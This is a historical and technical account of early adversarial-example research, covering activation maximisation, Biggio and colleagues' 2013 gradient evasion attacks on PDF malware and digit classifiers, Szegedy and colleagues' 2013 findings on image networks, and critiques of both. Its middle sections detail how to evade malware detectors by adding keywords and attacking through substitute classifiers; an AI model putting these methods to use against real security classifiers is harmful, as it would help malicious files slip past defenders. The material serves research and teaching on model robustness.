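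*x*\* = the *x* that maximises *h*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = *ρ*.

The constraint fixes the length of the input at *ρ*. Without it, the search could often raise the activation indefinitely by making the input larger. For a unit that only computes a weighted sum, the best input is a scaled copy of the weights. With weights (2, −1) and a length of 1, for example, it is about (0.894, −0.447). In the first layer, activation maximisation therefore gives the same picture as displaying the weights, but it also produces pictures for later layers, where the weights can't be displayed this way.

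Erhan and colleagues applied gradient search to networks trained without class labels on handwritten digits and small patches of natural photographs. They started from random inputs, and different starting points usually led to much the same pattern for a given unit. On digits, the patterns for higher units tended to look like strokes or parts of numerals. These results were encouraging because they suggested that the units had learned something a person could interpret. They gave no reason to suspect that a slight change to a real digit could mislead the network.

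Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman, at Oxford, did the same for whole classes of ImageNet photographs in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For a class *c* they looked for the image *I* that maximises

*S*(*c*, *I*) − *λ*‖*I*‖²,

where *S* is the network's score for the class and *λ* controls a penalty on large pixel values. They used the score rather than the probability because a search can also raise a probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, which says less about the class of interest. The search began with an image of all zeros, which for this network stood for the average training photograph. The results were ghostly pictures in which a viewer could often make out several overlapping copies of the object, such as the heads and necks of geese.

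The penalty partly determines how recognisable such pictures are. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced further penalties because earlier versions of the search had produced less recognisable images. A clear picture of a goose is therefore evidence that the network responds to goose-like shapes, but not that it responds only to them.

Simonyan and colleagues also computed the input gradient of a class score for real photographs, and used it to map the pixels that mattered most. They pointed out that these are the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. An attacker needs this information, but Simonyan and colleagues used it to locate the object in each photograph. Their paper appeared in December 2013, the same month as Szegedy and colleagues' paper.

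### Why these searches did not find adversarial examples

Like adversarial attacks, all of these methods use the gradient of a fixed network with respect to its input. They differ from attacks in their starting point and what they hold constant.

| Search | Starting input | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Equal values for each unknown letter | None | Recover a spelling |
| Vasconcelos | Random pixels | Each pixel stays in its normal range | See what the network accepts |
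| Erhan and colleagues | Random values | Fixed length of the whole input | See what a unit responds to |
| Simonyan and colleagues | Average photograph | Penalty on the length of the whole input | See what represents a class |
| Szegedy and colleagues | Correctly classified image | Smallest possible change to that image | Make the network give a wrong answer |

The limit on the search matters most, because only a search that stays close to a photograph of known class can show that the network is wrong about an input it should get right. Erhan and colleagues and Simonyan and colleagues both restricted the overall size of the pixel values, but not the image's distance from a real one. Such a search can end far from any real image, and it has no correct answer to compare with the network's. If the result looks something like a goose, the network seems to have learned well. If it looks like static,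 the natural conclusion is that the search has moved outside the range of inputs the network was built to handle.

Dumitru Erhan, who had worked on these searches at Montreal, moved to Google and co-wrote the paper with Szegedy. Two of his three co-authors from 2009, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, co-wrote the first GAN paper. Both groups therefore included people who had known how to search inputs by gradient for several years before either paper appeared, and neither group needed to learn the method from the other.

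## Gradient attacks on digit and malware classifiers, 2013

In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, at the University of Tübingen, built a classifier to detect malicious PDF files and then tried to fool it. According to a passage Biggio quoted in an October 2025 keynote, their most aggressive attack succeeded with about half of the malicious files against a linear classifier but only 0.025% against a nonlinear one. They suspected that the nonlinear classifier was robust because its calculations were hard to reverse. Biggio and Roli recall that this made them wonder how well an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers would work. They realised that the input gradient would show which features to change.

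Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, turned the idea into a general method in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), which they presented in Prague that September.

### Lowering the score within a limit

The attack applies to any classifier that computes a smoothly varying score *g*(*x*) and labels the input *x* malicious if the score is zero or more, and legitimate if it is negative. The attacker starts with a malicious sample *x*⁰ and looks for

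*x*\* = the *x* that minimises *g*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*⁰) ≤ *d*ₘₐₓ.

Here *d* measures how much the sample has changed, and *d*ₘₐₓ is the largest change allowed. The right measure depends on the application. For spam it might be the number of altered words. For malicious PDF files, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) suggests using the increase in file size, because larger files take longer to transmit and so infect fewer computers.

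The attacker uses the whole allowance to push the score as far below zero as possible, because a sample that only just passes would be caught if the classifier's owner adjusted the threshold slightly.

Doing this by gradient descent requires the slope of the score for every feature. For a linear classifier, the slopes are the weights. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the nonlinear type that Šrndić and Laskov had tested, compares the input with stored training examples *xᵢ*:

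*g*(*x*) = Σ *αᵢ yᵢ* exp(−*γ*‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖²) + *b*

The label *yᵢ* is +1 for malicious examples and −1 for legitimate ones, *αᵢ* is the weight of each example, *b* is a constant, and *γ* controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The gradient is

−2*γ* Σ *αᵢ yᵢ* exp(−*γ*‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖²)(*x* − *xᵢ*).

Moving the sample against the gradient takes it away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby legitimate ones. The attacker doesn't have to reverse the classifier's calculations, so the difficulty of reversing them offers no protection.

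Biggio and colleagues also used the chain rule to derive the gradient for a neural network with one hidden layer. Williams had done essentially the same calculation in 1986, but Biggio and colleagues cite none of the work on network inversion. They name a 2002 method by Golland for interpreting kernel classifiers as their inspiration, so they seem to have arrived at the input gradient independently of that earlier work.

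### The density term

Gradient descent on the classifier's score can fail because training shapes the score only near the training examples, and elsewhere it can take almost any form. Suppose a classifier draws a closed boundary around the legitimate samples and treats everything outside it as malicious. A search that starts outside may reach a region with no training examples, where the score is flat, and stop there without crossing the boundary.

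Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the attacker for approaching known legitimate samples. The attacker now minimises

*F*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) − (*λ*/*n*) Σ exp(−*d*(*x*, *xᵢ*)/*h*),

where the sum runs over *n* legitimate samples. Each contributes 1 if *x* matches it exactly, and less the further away it is. The bandwidth *h* sets how quickly the contribution shrinks. With *h* = 10, for example, a legitimate file that differs by 5 keywords contributes 0.61, and one that differs by 30 contributes 0.05. The sum is thus an estimate of how densely legitimate samples surround *x*, and *λ* determines how much this counts relative to the score. Setting *λ* to zero removes the term.

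The search repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of *F* at the current sample and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the sample a fixed distance against the gradient.
3. If the sample is now more than *d*ₘₐₓ from the original, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Stop when a step no longer lowers *F* appreciably.

Some features, such as the number of times a keyword appears, can only be whole numbers. The attacker then changes one feature at a time, choosing the one with the steepest slope among those that can be changed in a way that lowers *F*.

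The density term makes the path less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score. But it also makes the search less likely to get stuck.

An attacker who uses the density term tries to make an input that both fools the classifier and resembles real data, which is somewhat like the task of a GAN's generator. But the density estimate is a fixed formula applied to stored examples, not a network that learns.

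Later attacks dropped the density term. Biggio (2022), in *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, describes a simpler remedy from 2015, which is to start the search from a sample already in the target class. Severi and Oprea (2021), in *CY 7790, Lecture 5*, note that modern attacks don't use density estimates, possibly because modern datasets are larger and cover the input space more evenly.

### Attacking through a substitute

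Biggio and colleagues considered attackers with two levels of knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained weights, and can compute the gradient directly. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier, but not the weights or the training data.

The attacker with limited knowledge can still collect similar samples, for example by intercepting network traffic or gathering emails from another source. If the target classifier accepts queries, the attacker submits these samples and records the outputs. The attacker then trains a substitute classifier on the samples and outputs, runs the gradient attack on the substitute, and uses the result against the real target. Lowd and Meek's attacker had also queried a linear filter, but to measure its weights rather than to train a copy.

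Attacking a target through a substitute model works only because an adversarial example built against one model often fools another, which researchers now call transfer. Pushing the substitute's score as low as possible also helps, because its boundary is never in exactly the same place as the target's, and a sample that barely crosses one may not cross the other.

### Turning a 3 into a 7

The first experiment demonstrated the attack on MNIST digits. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images to separate 3s from 7s, treating the 3s as malicious samples. An attacker with perfect knowledge then altered a 3 that the classifier had recognised correctly.

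The changes to all 784 pixels could add up to at most 5,000 grey levels, on a scale where black and white are 255 levels apart. This is enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white, or to change every pixel by about 6 levels. Each step added 10 levels of change, so the attack could reach the limit in 500 steps.

Biggio and colleagues showed the altered 3 when the classifier first classified it as a 7, and again after step 500. Without the density term, the score fell quickly, and Biggio later presented the result as proof that a few modifications are enough to mislead a classifier. The digit didn't look much like a 7 in either picture. The attack had succeeded by making it unlike the 3s the classifier had been trained on.

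With the density term, at *λ* = 10, the score fell more slowly, but the altered images strongly resembled a 7, and the final one looked like a mixture of the two digits. This classifier could be fooled without the term, but including it shows what the attacker gains by imitating the other class.

### Hiding malicious PDF files

The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. Five times, Biggio and colleagues split them at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing. They represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords, which identify the types of object in a PDF.

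Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy because the format allows a file to include later versions of itself. The attacker could therefore increase keyword counts but not reduce them, and could add at most 50 keywords in total. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly blocked 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured how many malicious files it missed. The threshold is rather imprecise because a test set contained only about 250 legitimate files, and 0.5% of that is roughly one file.

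The table summarises the results for an attacker with perfect knowledge.

| Classifier | Without the density term | With the density term (*λ* = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | Missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 added keywords | Missed fewer files for the same number of added keywords |
| Support vector machine with RBF kernel | Held out somewhat better than the linear one | Missed many more files, at least with *γ* = 1 |
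| Neural network with one hidden layer | Resisted most attacks | Missed many more files |

The linear classifier was easy to defeat because its gradient is the same everywhere. The attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, which appears mainly in legitimate files. Lowd and Meek had found that changing one feature in this way requires the smallest total change when the total is the sum of the changes to each feature. In the worked example with weights (2, −1), a total change of 0.3 lowers the score by 0.6 if it is all applied to the first value, but by only 0.45 if it is split equally between the two.

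The neural network appeared much more secure, but mainly because the attack's search stopped where the network's score was nearly flat. The score is the output of a sigmoid, *g* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), where *s* is the weighted sum from the hidden layer, so its gradient includes the factor *g*(1 − *g*). This factor is 0.25 when *s* = 0 but about 0.00005 when *s* = 10, where the network rates the file as almost certainly malicious. A step there hardly changes the score, and the search stops. An attacker could avoid this problem by lowering *s* instead of *g*, although the hidden units can also become flat in the same way. In his 2025 keynote, Biggio warned more generally that a failed attack does not show that no adversarial example exists.

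The density term got the search moving again. With *λ* = 500, *h* = 10 and up to 50 legitimate neighbours, adding one keyword can change this term by about as much as the entire range of the network's score. The successful attacks on neural networks therefore depended a good deal on imitating legitimate files, as well as on the network's gradient.

Without the density term, attacks through a substitute classifier trained on just 100 files succeeded almost as often as attacks that used the real classifier's weights. The attacker did not need the target's outputs to train the substitute, since the files' true labels gave similar results. However, the 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data, and the substitute was always the same type of classifier as the target. A real attacker might have to use less similar data and a different type of classifier.

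Biggio and colleagues concluded that keyword counts alone might not be a sound basis for detecting malicious PDFs. They suggested training classifiers to accept only files that closely resemble known legitimate ones, or adding attack samples to the training data, but expected either defence to block more legitimate files. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable, contrary to what they had thought a year earlier.

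### Why visible changes did not matter

The attack was not designed to keep the changes to the digits small. It kept altering the image up to the allowed limit even after the classifier had given the wrong answer, and the density term, by design, made a 3 look more like a 7. The way the limit measured change probably also made the changes more visible. Biggio and Roli observe that limiting the sum of the changes tends to produce a few strongly altered pixels, like salt and pepper, whereas limiting their ordinary geometric length spreads a faint blur over the whole image.

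None of this was a problem for the malware experiment, because a PDF containing code that attacks the computer is malicious however many harmless objects surround that code. As long as the code still works, the file remains malicious after any alteration within the experiment's limit on changes, and nobody compares the altered file with the original.

For a digit, however, the correct answer depends on what a person sees. If an altered 3 looks like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, the classifier may not be wrong to call it a 7. The digits made the algorithm's behaviour visible, but they are weaker evidence of a classifier's mistakes than the PDF files are.

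Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that the smallest successful change measures how sensitive a classifier is, but a real attacker would change the input as much as they could and aim for the most confident misclassification. They point out that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later used high-confidence attacks to break several defences that had seemed to work against minimal ones. This is a good argument about testing security, but the size of the change is still relevant to what classifiers have learned, which was the question that interested Szegedy and colleagues.

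### Who discovered adversarial examples?

Biggio and Roli describe the gradient attacks of 2013 and the work of Szegedy and colleagues as a "parallel discovery" from different starting points. They make the stronger claim of rediscovery only about later findings in deep learning, such as the use of substitute classifiers against defences that hide the gradient. In his 2025 keynote, however, Biggio listed adversarial examples themselves as "independently re-discovered" by Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues. Severi and Oprea, who were not involved in either paper, treat the discoveries as simultaneous.

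The Prague conference took place about three months before Szegedy and colleagues released their paper in December 2013. Biggio and Roli's timeline makes the gap look larger because it uses the dates of peer-reviewed publication, which fall in different years. Still, the security researchers published first, and their paper arguably describes the first gradient attacks on trained nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Researchers had used gradients to search a network's inputs much earlier, but not to evade a classifier.

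The paper also tested substitute classifiers before Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer. Biggio and Roli limit this claim to substitutes of the same type trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues also found transfer between networks with different numbers of layers.

The 2013 paper and the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues both describe the classifier of 3s and 7s as linear. The paper's attacks on nonlinear classifiers were against PDF detectors. Biggio and Roli's later claim that the paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms is therefore doubtful. Biggio repeats the claim of nonlinearity in his slides from 2022 and 2025, where he states that the digit classifier used an RBF kernel.

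The neural networks in the 2013 paper had a single hidden layer, its only images were handwritten digits, and its changes to those images were visible. It gave readers no reason to expect that a network could recognise a photograph correctly and then misclassify a copy that looked the same. Biggio and Roli themselves attribute the enormous interest that followed to the discovery of this effect.

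## The discovery at Google, 2011 to 2014

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, discovered this effect about two years before the Prague conference but did not publish it until three months after the conference. In an interview with the company Scale AI, he said he found the examples in 2011 and then left them "in my drawer". He and his manager planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he said he was "too lazy" to write it.

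Wojciech Zaremba, then at New York University, eventually suggested combining the discovery with other people's findings in a joint paper on the odd properties of neural networks. Some of the others dropped out because they thought their results weren't interesting enough, so most of the paper was about Szegedy's examples. Szegedy said that if he had known this would happen, he would have written it with Zaremba or alone, and called it "Adversarial Examples". "Blind Spots in Neural Networks" remains as the heading of the paper's main section.

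Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* explains the delay differently, saying that the Google team waited two years to be sure the effect was real and not an anomaly. Both explanations may be true. The 2011 date relies on Szegedy's memory, but he must have made the discovery by 2012, because Goodfellow has an e-mail about it that Yoshua Bengio sent that year. The news had therefore reached Montreal at least a year before the paper appeared.

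In the published highlights of the interview, Szegedy does not explain what he was trying to do in 2011. The closest thing to an explanation is a second-hand account in Chadha (2020), *What are adversarial examples?*, which is a set of notes on a lecture Goodfellow gave at Stanford. According to these notes, Szegedy wanted to understand how his network recognised images. He took a picture of one object and followed the gradient to try to turn it into another object. The network's answer changed, but the picture looked almost the same.

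This is plausible because Erhan and colleagues had used the same kind of search in 2009, though theirs did not start from a real photograph. However, the notes date the story to 2013, so they are not reliable on details.

### The authors and the name

Seven people wrote the paper. Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and Dumitru Erhan worked at Google, Zaremba and Joan Bruna at New York University, Goodfellow at the Université de Montréal, and Rob Fergus at both New York University and Facebook. They released it on 21 December 2013, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Banff in April 2014.

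The paper describes no attacker, although the name Goodfellow coined, "adversarial examples", suggests one. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what the examples revealed about neural networks, and they cite none of the security research on spam and malware. Alexandr Wang, who interviewed Szegedy for Scale AI, remarked that the paper had presented the examples almost as a curiosity, whereas people now discuss them mainly as a safety problem. ICLR (2024) made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on attacks and defences.

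### Single units and random directions

The paper's first finding concerns the units in a network's higher layers. Researchers had tried to interpret a unit by collecting the images that activated it most strongly. If those images all showed white flowers, for example, they concluded that the unit detected white flowers.

Szegedy and colleagues compared choosing images by a single unit with choosing them by an arbitrary mixture of units. The first method finds the images *x* with the largest values of one entry in *φ*(*x*), the list of a layer's activations. The second finds the images with the largest values of the weighted sum *φ*(*x*)·*v*, where *v* is a random direction. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the images chosen by the second method seemed to have as much in common as those chosen by the first. One random direction selected images of white dogs. They concluded that the information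 lies in the layer's activations as a whole and not in individual units.

The evidence for this is a few rows of pictures and the authors' judgement of what they have in common. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned this evidence when he presented the paper to a reading group on 13 November 2014. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, posted in 2019, he points out that people are very good at finding a theme in random collections, and asks how much meaning they would see in an equally large set of randomly chosen images. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that single units look no more meaningful than random mixtures, but not that either is meaningful.

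### Searching for the smallest change

The second finding is the one that made the paper famous. For an image *x* with *m* pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong class *l*, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation *r* that will

minimise ‖*r*‖₂, subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the ordinary length of the perturbation. The first condition requires the classifier *f* to give the wrong answer, and the second keeps every pixel within its valid range, so the result is still an image.

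The first condition is difficult to handle directly because the class changes abruptly at a boundary, which gives a gradient search nothing to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the wrong class, which changes smoothly:

minimise *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*), subject to *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to class *l*. The constant *c* sets how strongly the search is penalized for changing the image. If *c* is too high, the search barely changes the image and the class stays the same. If it is too low, the search succeeds but changes the image more than necessary.

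The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) illustrates this. The input (0.4, 0.5) has a score of 0.3, so the answer is A. The shortest change that reaches the boundary has a length of 0.3/√5, or about 0.134. With the usual loss for class B, log(1 + *e*ˢ), where *s* is the score, the search gives these results:

| *c* | Length of the change | New score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.30 | A |
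| 1.2 | 0.068 | 0.15 | A |
| 1.1 | 0.149 | −0.03 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.396 | −0.59 | B |

The best value of *c* is just under 1.12, the highest value at which the class still changes. Szegedy and colleagues write that they looked for the minimum *c* that works, but this appears to be a mistake, because a smaller *c* in their formula permits a larger change to the input.

For each value of *c*, they ran L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, which helps it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. They used a version that also keeps each variable between fixed limits, because pixel values have a fixed range.

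This procedure would find the smallest change exactly if the loss were convex, with a single valley. A neural network's loss can have many valleys as the input varies, and the search may settle in one that isn't the deepest, so the change it finds works but may not be the smallest. The main finding still holds, because any smaller change would be even harder to see. But ranking networks by the size of the changes is risky, since a network that seems to need a large change may only be harder to search.

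### Photographs and digits

Szegedy and colleagues got their most striking results with AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They took photographs that it classified correctly and altered them until it labelled them all "ostrich". They showed the originals and altered copies side by side, and had to magnify the differences tenfold to make them visible. They state that they chose the examples at random.

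They measured distortion as the root mean square of the change per pixel,

√(Σ(*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*)²/*n*),

where *n* is the number of pixel values. Over 64 images, the average was 0.0065. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, this is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

They also tested a network with about a billion weights that had learned from some ten million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a classifier on top of it to recognise cars, then altered pictures of cars until the classifier no longer recognised them. They report finding an adversarial example close to every image they tried, for every network they studied.

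Most of the measurements come from much smaller classifiers trained on MNIST. Three were linear and differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Two were neural networks with two hidden layers, and one was trained on the features of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

| Classifier | Error on test digits | Average distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
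| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The distortion is the average amount needed to make the classifier wrong about every training image. For the digits it is about 0.06, or some 15 steps out of 255, which is roughly ten times as large as for the photographs. Szegedy and colleagues call the changes "imperceptible" in the abstract on Google's website but "hardly perceptible" in the February 2014 version, and the second wording suits the digits better.

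The table also shows that the problem extended beyond deep networks. The linear classifier with weak weight decay was about as easy to fool as the two neural networks. Stronger weight decay made linear classifiers harder to fool but much worse at classifying ordinary digits.

Random noise had far less effect than changes computed for the purpose. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel is larger than the perturbations that fooled the two neural networks every time, yet it caused no errors in either. Szegedy and colleagues also showed digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. (Shalizi's notes give the standard deviation of this noise as 0.1, but the version of February 2014 gives 1. The larger figure fits the other results, since even noise of 0.3 caused errors in only about 5% of cases.)

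### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues expected the smallest perturbation that would fool a network to depend on chance details of its training, so a second network starting from different random weights should have different weaknesses. To check this, they tested the adversarial examples made for each MNIST classifier on the other classifiers. The table shows how often the two neural networks and the autoencoder misclassified these examples.

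| Images altered to fool | Distortion | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Nothing (random noise) | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
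| Nothing (random noise) | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

Some of the examples clearly transfer. Those made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit one a fifth of the time, while random noise of 0.1, a larger distortion, caused it no errors. But Szegedy and colleagues' claim that "a relatively large fraction" transfer is generous for several of these pairs. The highest rates come from the largest distortions, but size alone cannot explain them, because noise twice as large caused far fewer errors.

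The error rates for linear classifiers overstate how well the adversarial examples transferred. The linear classifier with strong weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

Szegedy and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effect of a network's design from that of its training data. They divided the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half, and a third network, with the same design as one of the first two, on the second half. They then altered test images to fool each network and gave the altered images to all three. Each network got about 2% of the unaltered test images wrong.

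| Images altered to fool | Distortion | A: 100 and 100 units, first half | B: 123 and 456 units, first half | C: 100 and 100 units, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| A, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, amplified | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
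| Nothing (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fooled one network transferred weakly to a network trained on the other half of the data, raising its error rate by only three to six percentage points. This is partly because such changes barely cross the first network's decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues had avoided this problem by pushing the score as low as their limit on the changes allowed. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, transfer between the halves rose to 22–50%.

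The amplified results are the paper's best evidence that adversarial examples are not accidents of a particular network or training set. The two halves had no images in common, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But both halves came from the same collection, and all these networks were small. Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results yet for convolutional networks, the type normally used for images, and reported no transfer rates for ImageNet.

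### Training on adversarial examples

The obvious next step after finding a network's blind spots with an algorithm is to train the network on them. Szegedy and colleagues compared this with hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique in which engineers find the training examples a model gets most wrong and give them more weight in the next round. They also noted that engineers already trained networks on slightly distorted images. Those distortions stay the same throughout training, whereas adversarial examples can change as the network's weaknesses change.

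They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on a mix of the original digits and a pool of adversarial examples, continually replacing some of the pool. The test error fell below 1.2%. Networks of this size reached about 1.6% with weight decay alone, and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The improvement over dropout amounts to only about ten fewer errors on the 10,000 test digits.

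The improvement came only when the researchers generated adversarial examples for every layer, not just for the input images. They altered each layer's outputs and trained the layers above on the altered values. Examples for the higher layers seemed to help more than those for the input.

Szegedy and colleagues measured the retrained network's error on ordinary digits but did not report whether it was harder to fool. Shalizi noticed this omission and wondered whether the training had merely moved the adversarial examples somewhere else. Lowd and Meek, by contrast, had tested their retrained spam filters against the attack. The results from Szegedy and colleagues, which they called preliminary, are better evidence that training on adversarial examples can improve accuracy than that it defends against them.

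### How much a network can magnify a change

To find out how a small change to an image could have such a large effect, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. For layer *k*, they looked for a number *Lₖ* such that

‖*φₖ*(*x* + *r*) − *φₖ*(*x*)‖ ≤ *Lₖ*‖*r*‖

for every input *x* and every change *r*. Mathematicians call such a number a Lipschitz constant. A layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights and sets negative results to zero cannot magnify a change by more than the weights alone can. For a single unit with weights (2, −1), the most they can magnify it is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24.

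The layers act one after another, so the product *L₁* × *L₂* × … × *L*ₖ limits how much the whole network can magnify a change in its input. The bounds for AlexNet were 2.75 for the first layer, between 7 and 11 for the next four, and between 3.12 and 4 for the last three. Their product is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues noted that even the first layer could magnify a change.

The large total is only an upper bound on the magnification, so it doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist. The actual magnification may be far smaller. Suppose one layer multiplies its first value by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10 and the product is 100, but together the two layers leave every input unchanged. The bound also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all the scores in the last layer by 10 makes the bound 10 times as large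 without changing any classification.

A bound that was small relative to the gap between the top two scores would guarantee that no slight change to the input could alter the answer. Szegedy and colleagues noted this and proposed penalising large bounds during training. They also acknowledged that the analysis does not explain why adversarial examples transfer.

Shalizi also objected that a Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space, including inputs that look nothing like a photograph, whereas adversarial examples occur close to real images. A network might have a very large constant because of how it responds to meaningless inputs, and still be stable around every photograph.

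### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable but are found near almost every image. They compared them to the rational numbers, the numbers that can be written as fractions. There is a fraction as close as you like to any point on a line, but the chance that a randomly chosen point is a fraction is zero. If adversarial examples were like this, ordinary test images would almost never include one, but a deliberate search would always find one. This would explain how a network could do well on new photographs but fail to recognise copies that look the same.

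The comparison cannot be literally correct. A network's scores vary continuously with its input, so if an altered image scores higher for "ostrich" than for any other class, all images close enough to it do too. Adversarial examples therefore fill regions with some volume, however small, unlike the fractions on a line. For the same reason, every correctly and clearly classified image has a small region around it that contains no adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues offered the comparison only as a possible explanation, and said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

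A looser version, in which the pockets are small but not infinitely small, fits the paper's findings that the search found an adversarial example near every image and that random noise almost never produced one.

But a single flat boundary would produce the same pattern. A distortion of 0.06 on a 784-pixel MNIST image has a length of 0.06 × √784, or about 1.7. Suppose a flat boundary lies at this distance from the image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel is longer, about 2.8, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. The part directed towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it would have to be 17 standard deviations from its average for the image to cross. So the failure of random noise is evidence that few directions lead to a mistake, but not that the mistakes lie in small pockets.

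Two of the paper's other results count against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. The linear classifiers had adversarial examples too, and a linear classifier has no pockets, because flat boundaries divide its input space into one large region per class. When Szegedy and colleagues amplified the distortions in the split-data experiment by about two-thirds, the images still fooled the original network every time, and they fooled the other networks far more often than before. If the examples had been in small pockets, the amplification should have pushed many of them out the other side.

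Pockets also don't explain transfer, since there is no obvious reason why networks trained on different images should have them in the same places. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed instead that networks are fooled because they behave too much like linear classifiers. In 2019, MIT News reported another explanation, that classifiers rely on features that people overlook but that help in recognising objects.

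### A statistician's response

Members of Shalizi's reading group suggested ideas similar to both the pockets explanation and the geometric one. Martin Azizyan observed that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of inputs without any effect on its average error. Shalizi agreed, but suggested it would be hard to prove that there was a "countable dense subset of adversarial dogs". David Choi asked whether the effect might be common to all classifiers with high-dimensional inputs. In a space with many dimensions, most of a region's volume is close to its surface, so most images could be close to a boundary between classes.

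Shalizi suggested that nothing in training requires a network to treat similar images alike in the large gaps between the training images. Training rewards the network only for its answers on that finite set, so in his view it is "doing exactly what it's designed to do". He wrote that ten million images is far fewer than the number of dimensions, which is wrong, because the images had far fewer than ten million pixel values. But his argument still holds, because ten million points are far too few to fill a space with even a few hundred dimensions.

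Gaps in the data do not fully explain the results, however. They allow a network to make mistakes near its training images but do not determine which mistakes, and networks trained on different images made some of the same ones. Shalizi also inferred that people and networks must judge similarity very differently, and suggested an experiment to find out what adversarial examples for humans would look like.

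He thought other kinds of classifier might have the same weakness, and wrote that someone should try the attack on a support vector machine. More than a year earlier, Biggio and colleagues had used gradients to attack support vector machines that classified digits and PDF files.

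## The invention of generative adversarial networks, May and June 2014

In May 2014, a month after the paper on adversarial examples appeared at ICLR, one of its co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, invented GANs. He was working on a different problem, which was how to build a good generative model. A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs of faces, and produces new ones like them. Neural networks could already classify photographs well but were still poor at generating them.

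### The trouble with Boltzmann machines

Goodfellow and many of his colleagues at Montreal favoured a generative model called the deep Boltzmann machine. It assigns every possible image *x* a number *E*(*x*), called its energy, and gives low-energy images a high probability:

*p*(*x*) = *e*^(−*E*(*x*)) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of *e*^(−*E*(*x*)) over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible images the size of an MNIST digit, so nobody can calculate *Z* by adding up the terms.

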